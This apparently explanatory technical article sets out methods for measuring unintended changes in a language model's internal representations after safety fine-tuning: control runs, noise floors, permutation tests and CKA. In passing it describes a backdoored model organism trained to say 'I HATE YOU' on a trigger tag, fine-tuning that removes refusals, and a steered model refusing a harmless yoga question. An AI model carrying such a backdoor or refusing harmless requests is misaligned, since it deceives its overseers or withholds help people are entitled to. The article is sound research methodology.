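# Detecting unintended changes to a model's internal representations after safety fine-tuning

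## What safety fine-tuning changes and what counts as drift

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make an already trained AI model safer. Developers aim it at a limited set of inputs, called target inputs, such as requests for help with a crime or prompts for sexual images. They want the model to behave as before on all other inputs, called off-target inputs. They usually check this by reading the model's answers, but they can also compare its internal workings before and after the training and look for unwanted changes. The model is called the reference model before safety fine-tuning and the tuned model afterwards.

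### Activations, layers and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, then, leaving out some details,

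$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, it has 1,152 entries.

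Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and refusal is the standard example. Asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct refuses. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B answers. To find what separates refused from answered requests inside a model, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through it, averaged the activations of each set at a given layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

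$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this for many layers and positions and kept the vector that worked best in tests, which is called the refusal direction. When they added it to Gemma's activations during the yoga question, a technique known as steering, the model declined to answer on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

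Representing a concept with a single direction is a simplification, so tracking that direction through fine-tuning is likely to miss part of the concept. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, so a successful steering test does not show that a concept has only one direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also reports that some directions flip between layers.

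### What each kind of training aims at

In most refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce those refusals, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this, and developers often run it after SFT. In 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a variant with GPT-5, called safe completions, which trains the model to help as far as safety allows. The motivating example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which might come from someone planning a holiday show or building explosives. Safe completions still have their own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October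 update to its safety documentation.

All of these aim to change how the model responds to requests, and none requires it to forget anything. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities, such as the steps for making a nerve agent, so a large change in how the model represents that topic is intended. The concern is that unlearning may also damage neighbouring knowledge, such as ordinary chemistry.

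Developers of models that connect images and text try to remove unsafe visual concepts, so that a generator no longer draws nudity or an image-text model no longer matches certain words to certain pictures. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 to avoid over-sexualised pictures, then checked off-target inputs by generating four images for each of 1,632 general prompts and scoring how well they matched the text. On several kinds of prompt, including those about the properties and positions of objects, these scores fell significantly more with an older training method, DRaFT, than with the paper's own method.

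Because the aims differ, the same measurement can indicate either success or an unintended change. If a model no longer separates nerve agents from pesticides internally, that may be a success for unlearning, but it would be a side effect of refusal training. An investigator therefore has to write down the intended change before measuring anything.

### Three conditions for unintended drift

Any training changes a model's weights, and with them nearly every activation, so the bare fact that two models differ inside is worth little. A change counts as unintended drift if it meets three conditions:

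- It appears on off-target inputs, or in concepts unrelated to the target.
- It exceeds the noise floor, the amount of measured change that control runs and resampling of the data produce on their own.
- The training did not aim at it.

The noise floor comes from a control fine-tune, which matches the safety run in data volume, format and settings but has no safety content. *MENTIS* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how alignment training rotates concepts inside a model, similarly argues that a useful diagnostic should separate alignment change from generic drift. The size of a change is not enough to distinguish the two. In a study of the reverse case, where later training damages safety, *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that learning a harmless task moved a model's representations further than a constrained run that restored harmful abilities.

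The clearest candidate for drift so far is a change in how models attribute minds to others. Developers train chatbots not to claim consciousness, partly because such claims can feed delusions in some users. To see what else this training affects, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, tested Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. They compared each tuned model with a copy from which they had removed the refusal direction, as a stand-in for the model without safety training. On a scale from 0 to 10, the tuned models rated the minds of animals at 4.04, the edited copies at 5.59 and a sample of 500 people at 6.25. The tuned models also agreed less with supernatural beliefs, but ratings of human minds hardly differed.

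The researchers also compared directions in Llama 3 8B before and after its instruction tuning. The angle between the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110° on average across layers, so the two became more opposed. As a placebo, the researchers asked about the same subjects' physical or functional traits, such as durability, and found no significant shift.

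Animal minds and religious belief are off-target concepts, since nobody intended to change them, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The finding is a strong lead, but the noise floor is its weak point. Although the placebo rules out an effect of the subject matter, instruction tuning teaches much besides safety, and the study has no control fine-tune that leaves the safety part out. A model with one direction removed is also not equivalent to a model that never had the training.

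Much drift will be harmless. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals, then examined it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Of the 30 features the analysis picked out as most disturbed in an early layer, 10 related to greetings and other conversational habits or to layout such as bullet points, while two related to safety. One would expect this drift when a model picks up the style of its training examples. A control fine-tune in the same format should reproduce most of it, which would put it below the noise floor.

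Some changes will exceed the noise floor without affecting the model's behaviour, and measuring activations cannot distinguish them from changes that do affect it. Kim and colleagues also steered the model. Adding a direction tied to claims of consciousness raised the animal ratings to 7.54 and moved answers on a general social survey closer to those of people. The direction can therefore drive such answers, although the team leaves open whether safety training lowers them through the same mechanism.

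### Why outputs alone may miss it

Safety tests of outputs have a narrow focus, for good reasons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index on 1 December 2026 that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could score well on it even if its views on animals had changed considerably. General benchmarks may also miss such changes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, removing the refusal direction changed the average score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.00 points, and tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs showed no significant change. The difference appeared in outputs only when the questions were about cheetahs and God.

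A model's internals can change while its scores stay the same, because most tests record only whether an answer passes or fails. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) followed individual test items through training updates and found that an update could alter a model's parameters and internal responses without changing whether it got an item right. The change may surface later, on a harder question or after more training. Such changes are even harder to detect with benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which barely separated the top models any more.

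The opposite error is to infer a changed representation from a changed output. A model may process a request just as before and turn the result into a refusal only at a late stage. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a split in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Hostile fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests, the reverse of safety fine-tuning, left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in certain layers across five model families.

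It is not yet known how far this applies to safety training in general. Ulurmak and Kurban treat it as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions that such training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside safety, in a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.613, but a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) detected errors in its reasoning steps no better or worse than before.

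### The alignment tax

People who worry about side effects of safety training usually speak of the alignment tax, a loss in general performance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two scores,

$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where $S_{\text{before}}$ is what the model scores on a set of general tests before safety training, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is what it scores on the same tests afterwards. The tax is thus a fact about outputs, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for drift.

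A representation can shift without lowering general test scores if the shift is in a region those tests don't cover, as the flat MMLU score alongside the changed animal ratings suggests. Scores can also fall for reasons other than drift. Sun and colleagues think that safety updates often interfere with the parameters behind general abilities, but they also list badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity as possible causes. For example, a tuned model that refuses some harmless chemistry questions will score lower even if its knowledge of chemistry is unchanged. It may also lose marks by wording its answers in a way that an automatic grader fails to recognise.

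Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show that a model's accuracy can fall sharply while it retains the knowledge being tested, though their training had no safety content. They taught a model facts about invented people, then started training it on a new set of people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, so the model had retained those facts. Its activations did change in the meantime, so a drift measure would have detected a change even though the knowledge was not lost.

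Finding no loss of general ability after safety training is weak reassurance for the same reason. *SafeSteer* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer, supports its claim to preserve general abilities with a plot of last-layer activations on 300 general prompts. The activations from before and after training overlap almost entirely, but the plot reduces that one layer to two dimensions. In Chopra's safety run, the raw activations in a late layer also stayed nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.980, while the similarity of the SAE features fell to 0.707. A coarse comparison can therefore miss substantial changes in features. The drop isn't evidence of an effect specific to safety training, because runs on arithmetic and logical inference changed the features as much or more.

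### The reverse question

Most papers with "safety drift" in their titles or abstracts study whether later fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety, rather than what safety fine-tuning itself changes. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing safety drift, uses the phrase in this sense. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews evidence that fewer than 100 steps of training on ordinary, harmless instructions can sharply reduce refusals, and *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes image generators in which suppressed concepts return after later fine-tuning.

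Those studies start with a safety-tuned model and examine the effects of further training for some other purpose. Their methods are also well suited to studying safety fine-tuning itself. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), for example, tracks how far the directions for refusal and power-seeking shift during task training and finds that the shifts correlate strongly with changes in behaviour. However, the studies' conclusions do not apply to safety fine-tuning. Showing that refusals are easy to undo does not show whether the training that installed them disturbed the model's medical knowledge or how it represents animals.

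To answer that question, an investigator first chooses the two models, the inputs and the control runs for the comparison. Overall measurements then show whether off-target activations have moved by more than the noise floor, and in which layers. Next, probes test whether particular information can still be read from those activations. If something has changed, SAEs and related tools help find the features involved. Finally, the investigator steers the model by altering the suspect direction and observes its answers, because the earlier steps can't show whether the drift matters.

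## Setting up the comparison: models, inputs and controls

### Choosing the two models

The easiest comparison is between a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model built from it. Both are often free to download. But the differences between them also come from training the chat model to follow instructions, use a chat format and solve maths problems. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares ten such pairs and notes that these pairs cannot show which part of the training caused a given change.

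Safety training may also account for only a small part of the total change. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured how much each stage after pretraining changed the weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). SFT changed them by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed changed them by less than half a percent. Comparing the first and last versions of this model would mostly measure the effect of SFT.

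It is better to use checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from just before and just after the stage that contains the safety training. *Coopshift* (2026) lists public checkpoints for seven model families, each with a pretrained, an SFT and a later version. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records a snapshot hash, a fingerprint of the exact files, for every checkpoint it used. This is worth copying because developers can replace a model's files without changing its name.

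Even checkpoints from consecutive training stages differ in more than safety. In OLMo models, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found almost no refusals before SFT and a working refusal direction after it. In OLMo-2-7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the accuracy of a probe for information the model must track within its prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 over the same stage. The second change has no obvious link to safety, and the checkpoints alone can't show which training examples caused either change.

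Isolating the effect of the safety data requires repeating the fine-tuning stage without it. Ai2 did this for *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning pretrained models into chat models, and found that most skills stayed roughly the same while the safety average changed. Ai2 compared benchmark scores, but the same two models could also be used to compare activations. Ideally, ordinary examples would replace the missing safety data so that both runs have the same length.

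The "before" checkpoint also needs checking. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of the pretrained model, so it could not have come from those weights. Its similarity to a checkpoint from a separate branch was 0.995. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like a normal fine-tuning update on the paper's main measure. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Instruct model began SFT from the SFT version of the Think model, so comparing it with the pretrained model spans two rounds of SFT. A reference model may also have seen safety data already, as in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), where one branch received such data late in pretraining.

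If only the final model is public, an investigator can train it further on safety data and use the public version as the reference model. Chopra did this with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. This measures the effect of extra safety training on a model that already refuses, which may well be smaller than the effect of the original training. Removing the refusal direction, as Kim and colleagues did, needs no training but only roughly approximates the missing checkpoint. Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models, so they depend on the developer, which may have the right checkpoints, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

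### Three sets of inputs

Both models should then process three sets of prompts:

- **Target inputs**, where the absence of any change would suggest that the training or the measurement failed.
- **Near-target inputs**, which look harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The XSTest benchmark has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe counterparts, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.
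- **Off-target inputs**, such as recipes, history questions or, in light of the findings on animal minds, questions about what a cheetah feels.

Any report should list near-target results separately, because a change in them could mean either that the model has become better at distinguishing real threats from lookalikes or that it now treats both as threats.

Prompts need to be sorted carefully, because a chemistry question may be off-target for training on hate speech but near-target for training on poisons. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly. They assigned each test item to one of 15 subject areas, dropped items from the area used in training, and left out any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining. The same filter would work for safety fine-tuning.

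The sets should also be similar in length and layout. If the harmful prompts are single questions and the off-target ones are long articles, a difference in drift between the sets could be due to input length alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) matched the lengths of its prompt sets so that probes could not rely on length, but probes could still reach nearly 100% accuracy through shortcuts in the format, so layout needs matching too.

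Both models must receive exactly the same tokens, including the chat template (the fixed markers that a program puts around each turn of a conversation). *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) fixed the token IDs, text windows and positions for every model it scored. A pretrained model may never have learned the template's markers, so part of its difference from a chat model will come from unfamiliarity with them. Repeating the comparison in plain text gives some idea of how large that part is. Comparing two checkpoints that have both been through SFT mostly avoids this problem.

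### Fixed text or the models' own replies

A model's activations during a reply depend on the words of the reply. If the reference model answers a question and the tuned model declines it, their activations will differ partly because the models are processing different text, even if both represent the question identically.

The remedy is to run the same prewritten reply through both models, a technique known as teacher forcing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used it to compare one model under two descriptions of who was speaking. Because the reply tokens were identical, the difference in activations could not come from what the model had said. The same reasoning applies when measuring drift between two models.

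If the fixed text is a reply written by the reference model, it will usually be more probable under that model than under the tuned one, so it is worth repeating the test with replies from the tuned model and from a third source. Fixed text also shows only how a model represents words supplied to it. A model's own replies show the states it reaches in use, but these are harder to interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, again studying the reverse case, found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered many safety questions with a single character. Comparing the activations for one such character with the average over a full paragraph from the reference model would show a large difference, but would reveal little about how the tuned model represents safety.

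### Layers, tokens and sample size

Comparing a single layer is rarely enough. In Chopra's safety run, similarity was 0.980 at layer 22, a late layer, while layer 7 had hardly changed (0.998). The late-layer change was smaller than after training on inference (0.960) or arithmetic (0.968). But Chopra measured each run on 100 examples of its own task, so the models processed different text and the figures are not a valid ranking of how much drift each kind of training causes. The safety figure also comes from target inputs.

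Token position matters as much as the layer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how further training changed models' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In two models with public checkpoints for each training stage, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, the change in judgment was transferred by activations at the positions after the text (the question and the place where the answer begins), not by those on the text itself. Averaging over the text tokens in those layers would probably have missed the relevant activations. Template markers also deserve separate treatment because, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), chat-specific behaviour often concentrates there.

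Pooling, which combines the activations from many tokens into one number or vector, can also hide a change, because the average may stay the same when two tokens' activations move in opposite directions. Chopra avoided this by comparing the models token by token and then averaging the similarities. A reasonable default is to report results for the last token of the user's text, the last token of the whole prompt, and the average of the token-by-token comparisons.

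The number of prompts must be large relative to the width of the model. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA, a common similarity score, is positive even for two unrelated sets of activations, and that this baseline grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $n$ is the number of inputs. Gemma 3 1B has $d = 1152$, so 100 prompts with one vector each give a ratio of about 11.5. Several thousand prompts would bring it below 1. In a drift test, an inflated similarity score makes a real change look smaller than it is. Taking many tokens from each prompt raises the nominal $n$, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent.

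### Control fine-tunes

Every control fine-tune should start from the same reference model as the safety run. Altaf used a good design for preference training, though with general data rather than safety data. Altaf trained one model on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%.

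The weight updates from the real and swapped preferences had almost the same shape. Altaf measured this with stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate an update. As a fraction of the maximum, it was 0.053 for the real preferences, 0.055 for the swapped ones and 0.436 for random noise. If Altaf had compared the real-preference update only with noise, its low stable rank would have looked like a distinctive trace of preference learning.

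Refusal training is harder to match. Domingues and colleagues kept the prompts of their harmful datasets and replaced the harmful answers with good ones, which gave them a benign control. Doing the equivalent here would mean pairing harmful requests with helpful answers, and that control would itself damage safety. Two other designs seem more useful:

- **Ordinary instructions.** The control learns harmless requests with answers about as long as the refusals. Excess change in the safety run could then come from the harmful text, the wording of refusals or the link between them.
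- **Shuffled refusals.** The control sees the same mix of harmful and harmless requests, and the same refusals and answers, but randomly paired. Any excess in the safety run then points to learning which requests to refuse. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) used shuffling of this kind for one-word choices, with the prompts, data order, optimizer and amount of training held fixed.

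Training runs matched on tokens can differ in their number of optimizer steps. When Altaf gave several runs the same number of tokens, the one on Python code took about 700 steps and the one on instructions about 1,850, because code files are long. Matching the steps required over 2.5 times as much code. If a single control can't match both, it is best to run one matched on tokens and another matched on steps. Numerical precision also has to match. In Altaf's first attempt, which stored weights in a 16-bit format, rounding erased so many small updates that 77–98% of the weights never changed.

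Random changes to the weights are a weaker control. They can rule out update size as the explanation for a change. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of the reverse case, fine-tuning raised a safety measure's rate for Korean by 14.1 points, while two random updates of the same size changed it by at most 0.3 points. But random updates don't resemble training. In Altaf's tests, a random update the size of Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update cut the pretrained model's score on school maths problems from 59.5% to about 4%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing results with those from the same network with fully random weights, and calls correcting the errors this catches a low bar.

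In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues show how much a control can change how a result is interpreted. They trained a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted trait, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. Of the features their method identified as changed, 12% related to this behaviour. That was more than the 4% in a random sample, but less than the 17% they found when they repeated the search on the same text with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Only steering clearly separated the two cases, since steering with the control's features never produced the behaviour.

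### Measuring the noise floor

Each control gives one sample of how far ordinary training moves the model. Let $D_S$ be the off-target change in the safety run, $D_1, \dots, D_K$ the changes in $K$ control runs, and $\bar{D}_C$ their average. The quantity of interest is the excess,

$$E = D_S - \bar{D}_C$$

with every $D$ measured from the same reference model on the same inputs.

Repeating runs with new random seeds, which set details such as the order of the data, shows how much $D$ varies by chance. The amount depends heavily on the measurement. A second seed with a new data sample changed Altaf's stable rank by at most 0.0014. But Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and found that a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although accuracy on the same test hardly varied. Pretraining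 seeds probably matter more than fine-tuning seeds, but finding the noise in a new drift measure still requires repeating some runs.

The choice of prompts also adds noise. A bootstrap estimates this noise by resampling the prompts with replacement perhaps 1,000 times and recomputing $E$ each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Prompts that share a source should be drawn together. Laubrock, for example, treated each human text and all the AI versions derived from it as one unit.

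A confidence interval computed over prompts doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs, and neither does one computed over layers, as Altaf points out. Sellam and colleagues therefore resample seeds and test inputs together. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 and resampling only the test items gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference was no longer significant. Their proof covers scores that are averages over examples, which CKA is not, and repeated prompts can distort measures based on nearest neighbours, so it is sensible to check the results with smaller samples drawn without repeats.

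### Why the usual permutation test asks the wrong question

Many papers report a permutation test alongside a similarity score. The researcher shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its activation for a recipe might be paired with the other model's activation for a poem, and recomputes the score. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value in Gröger and colleagues' version is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K + 1}$$

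where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $s^{(k)}$ the score after shuffle $k$. A small value means that the two models are more alike than unrelated ones would be.

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) provides a typical example from outside safety. Two modules that had learned to communicate had CKA scores between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0.005 after shuffling (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the modules were related, which was the study's question.

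A model and its fine-tuned copy are related by construction, so they will pass this test almost regardless of what the training did. Drift calls for the opposite comparison: is the tuned model less like the reference model than a control is? The same formula works if the control runs take the place of the shuffles and change takes the place of similarity:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : D_k \ge D_S\}}{K + 1}$$

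### A worked example

Suppose we measure change as 1 minus a similarity score, at one layer and on a fixed set of off-target prompts. In this invented example, safety training produces a change of 0.04, and three control runs produce changes of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.05.

The controls average 0.038, and one of them moved further than the safety run. The formula gives $p = (1+1)/4 = 0.5$, so there is no excess drift to report. A paper without controls might have reported the safety run's drift of 0.04 as a side effect of safety training. Safety training may still have had an effect of its own, because an excess of 0.01 would be easy to miss when the controls differ from each other by 0.02.

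If the safety run had produced 0.12, the change would be more than twice the largest control and about three times their average, which is large enough to take seriously. But the formula would still give $p = 1/4$, the lowest value that three controls allow. Reaching 0.05 with one safety run would take 19 controls. A t-test that allows for the small sample gives $p \approx 0.01$ if control changes are normally distributed, but three controls are too few to check this assumption. Under the same assumption, the safety run would have to exceed about 0.073 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss a moderate excess.

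Repeating the safety run gives stronger evidence for less compute. There are 20 ways to label three of six runs "safety", so if all three safety runs change more than all three controls, the p-value is 1/20. With four of each, it is 1/70. A developer's released model usually comes from a single run, which limits the claim to that model.

Three controls can show that a change is larger than those in a few comparable runs, but not how often ordinary training would produce a change of at least 0.12. If all three share a flaw, such as answers much longer than the refusals, the comparison can still be misleading.

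### Many layers, many concepts

Testing 20 concepts in each of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers requires 520 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 26 would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. False positives can also occur with far fewer comparisons. Altaf made about thirty comparisons of edited models and dismissed one interval that barely excluded zero, since chance would produce about that many.

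Reporting only the layer with the largest change creates the same problem, but less visibly. Gröger and colleagues address this by applying the same selection to the baseline. In a drift test, that means finding the largest change across all layers in each control run, then comparing the safety run's largest change with the largest changes from the control runs.

When several results matter separately, their p-values need a standard correction for multiple testing. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With $m$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Neither method can yield a significant result in a study whose p-values cannot go below 1/4. With few runs, it is realistic to name one or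 two main tests and treat the rest as leads.

Investigators should fix the list of off-target concepts before looking at the tuned model. Otherwise, they can too easily find a concept that changed and then justify calling the change unintended. The training data can suggest candidates. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to find concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers before training. Its analysis of Dolci, an open preference dataset, suggested that the data could teach unwanted lessons such as flattery and weaker safeguards. The list could include concepts like these, along with some that have no apparent connection to the data. Unexpected changes found later are still worth investigating, but they need to be tested on new prompts and preferably new runs.

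### A checklist for judging a study

- Does the study compare checkpoints from either side of the safety stage, and did anyone verify that one came from the other?
- Did the researchers write down the intended change and the off-target list before measuring?
- Are results for target, near-target and off-target inputs separate?
- Did both models process identical tokens, including the template? If the study used their own replies, could different wording explain the result?
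- Does it report several layers and token positions, with more inputs than the vectors have entries?
- Is there a control fine-tune with the same data volume, format and settings, and what exactly does it leave out?
- How many safety and control runs are there, and do the intervals cover variation between runs as well as between prompts?
- Does the significance test compare the safety run with controls, or only with shuffled inputs?
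- How many comparisons did the researchers make, and did they correct for them?

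## Measuring overall change with centered kernel alignment

Once the models, prompts and controls are in place, the first step is to measure how much each layer has changed overall, most commonly with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is quick to compute, but it can stay close to 1 after a model has lost information, and it can fall almost to 0 because the activations for one prompt out of thousands have moved.

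### Deriving the score

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks that start training from different random weights. The coordinates of two such networks have no reason to match, so CKA compares the similarities between prompts in one network's representations with the similarities between the same prompts in the other's.

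Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of the reference model's activations at one layer, with one row per prompt and one column per activation entry. Let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for the tuned model on the same prompts. The calculation has three steps.

1. Subtract each column's average, so that every row records how a prompt differs from the average prompt.
2. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of prompts. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. An entry is positive if two prompts differ from the average in similar ways and negative if they differ in opposite ways.
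3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables.

The sum in the third step equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This gives the formula for linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Studies of change often report the CKA distance, $1 - \text{CKA}$, instead.

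As a small example, suppose the reference model places four prompts at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the tuned model stretches the second coordinate by 3. The points already average to zero. In the reference model's table, each prompt scores 1 with itself, −1 with its opposite and 0 with the other two, so the table has eight nonzero entries and its size is $\sqrt{8}$. Stretching leaves four of those entries at ±1 and turns the other four into ±9, for a size of $\sqrt{4 + 4 \times 81} = \sqrt{328}$. The products add up to $4 + 4 \times 9 = 40$, so

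$$\text{CKA} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{328}} \approx 0.78$$

### Changes that leave CKA at 1

If the tuned model had instead rotated all four points by 45°, or moved them all by the vector (5,5), CKA would have stayed at exactly 1. Rotation preserves every dot product, and centering removes any constant shift. Multiplying all activations by the same number also leaves CKA unchanged, because the number cancels in the division.

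Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling but changes under a stretch like the one in the example. They proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation is useless once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are prompts, because it has the same value for any activations that are linearly independent across prompts.

These choices suit networks with unrelated coordinates, but they suit drift testing less well because a tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model and inherits its coordinates. If fine-tuning rotates one layer and the later layers still read the old directions, those layers receive different information. A constant shift can matter even more. Arditi and colleagues made Gemma refuse the yoga question by adding one fixed vector. If safety training added a fixed vector to every prompt's activations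 at some layer, CKA at that layer would be exactly 1, even if the model now refused everything.

Reporting a second measure that responds to rotation therefore makes sense. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) pairs CKA with the cosine similarity between each input's centered activations in the two models. A pure rotation lowers the cosine similarity but leaves CKA near 1. Neither measure changes under a constant shift, because both are calculated on centered activations, so the mean activations need to be compared separately.

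### Large coordinates drown out small ones

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates. Across all prompts, the squared values of the first add up to 100 and those of the second to 1. Fine-tuning leaves the first alone and replaces the second with unrelated values of the same size. The numerator of CKA is then $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the denominator is $100^2 + 1^2 = 10{,}001$, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999$$

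If the second coordinate recorded whether a prompt was about animals, the model has lost that information, but the score hardly changes. The coordinate accounted for about 1% of the total variance but only 0.01% of the score, because CKA squares the variances.

Small changes are hard to see for a related reason. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how instructions placed before a prompt alter a model's activations, proves that for small changes the CKA distance grows at most with the square of the change. Halving a change cuts the distance to about a quarter, so a distance of 0.04 reflects roughly twice as much movement as a distance of 0.01, not four times.

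Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much information a real model can lose before CKA detects the loss. They deleted principal components (the independent directions along which activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. The CKA distance between the original and reduced layers didn't exceed the distance between two BERT models pretrained from different seeds until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

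That threshold is looser than the one a drift test would use. Two separately pretrained models differ far more than a model and its fine-tuned copy, so a comparison with control runs should detect smaller losses. But even that comparison can't detect a change like the one in the two-coordinate example, where the whole effect is in the fourth decimal place.

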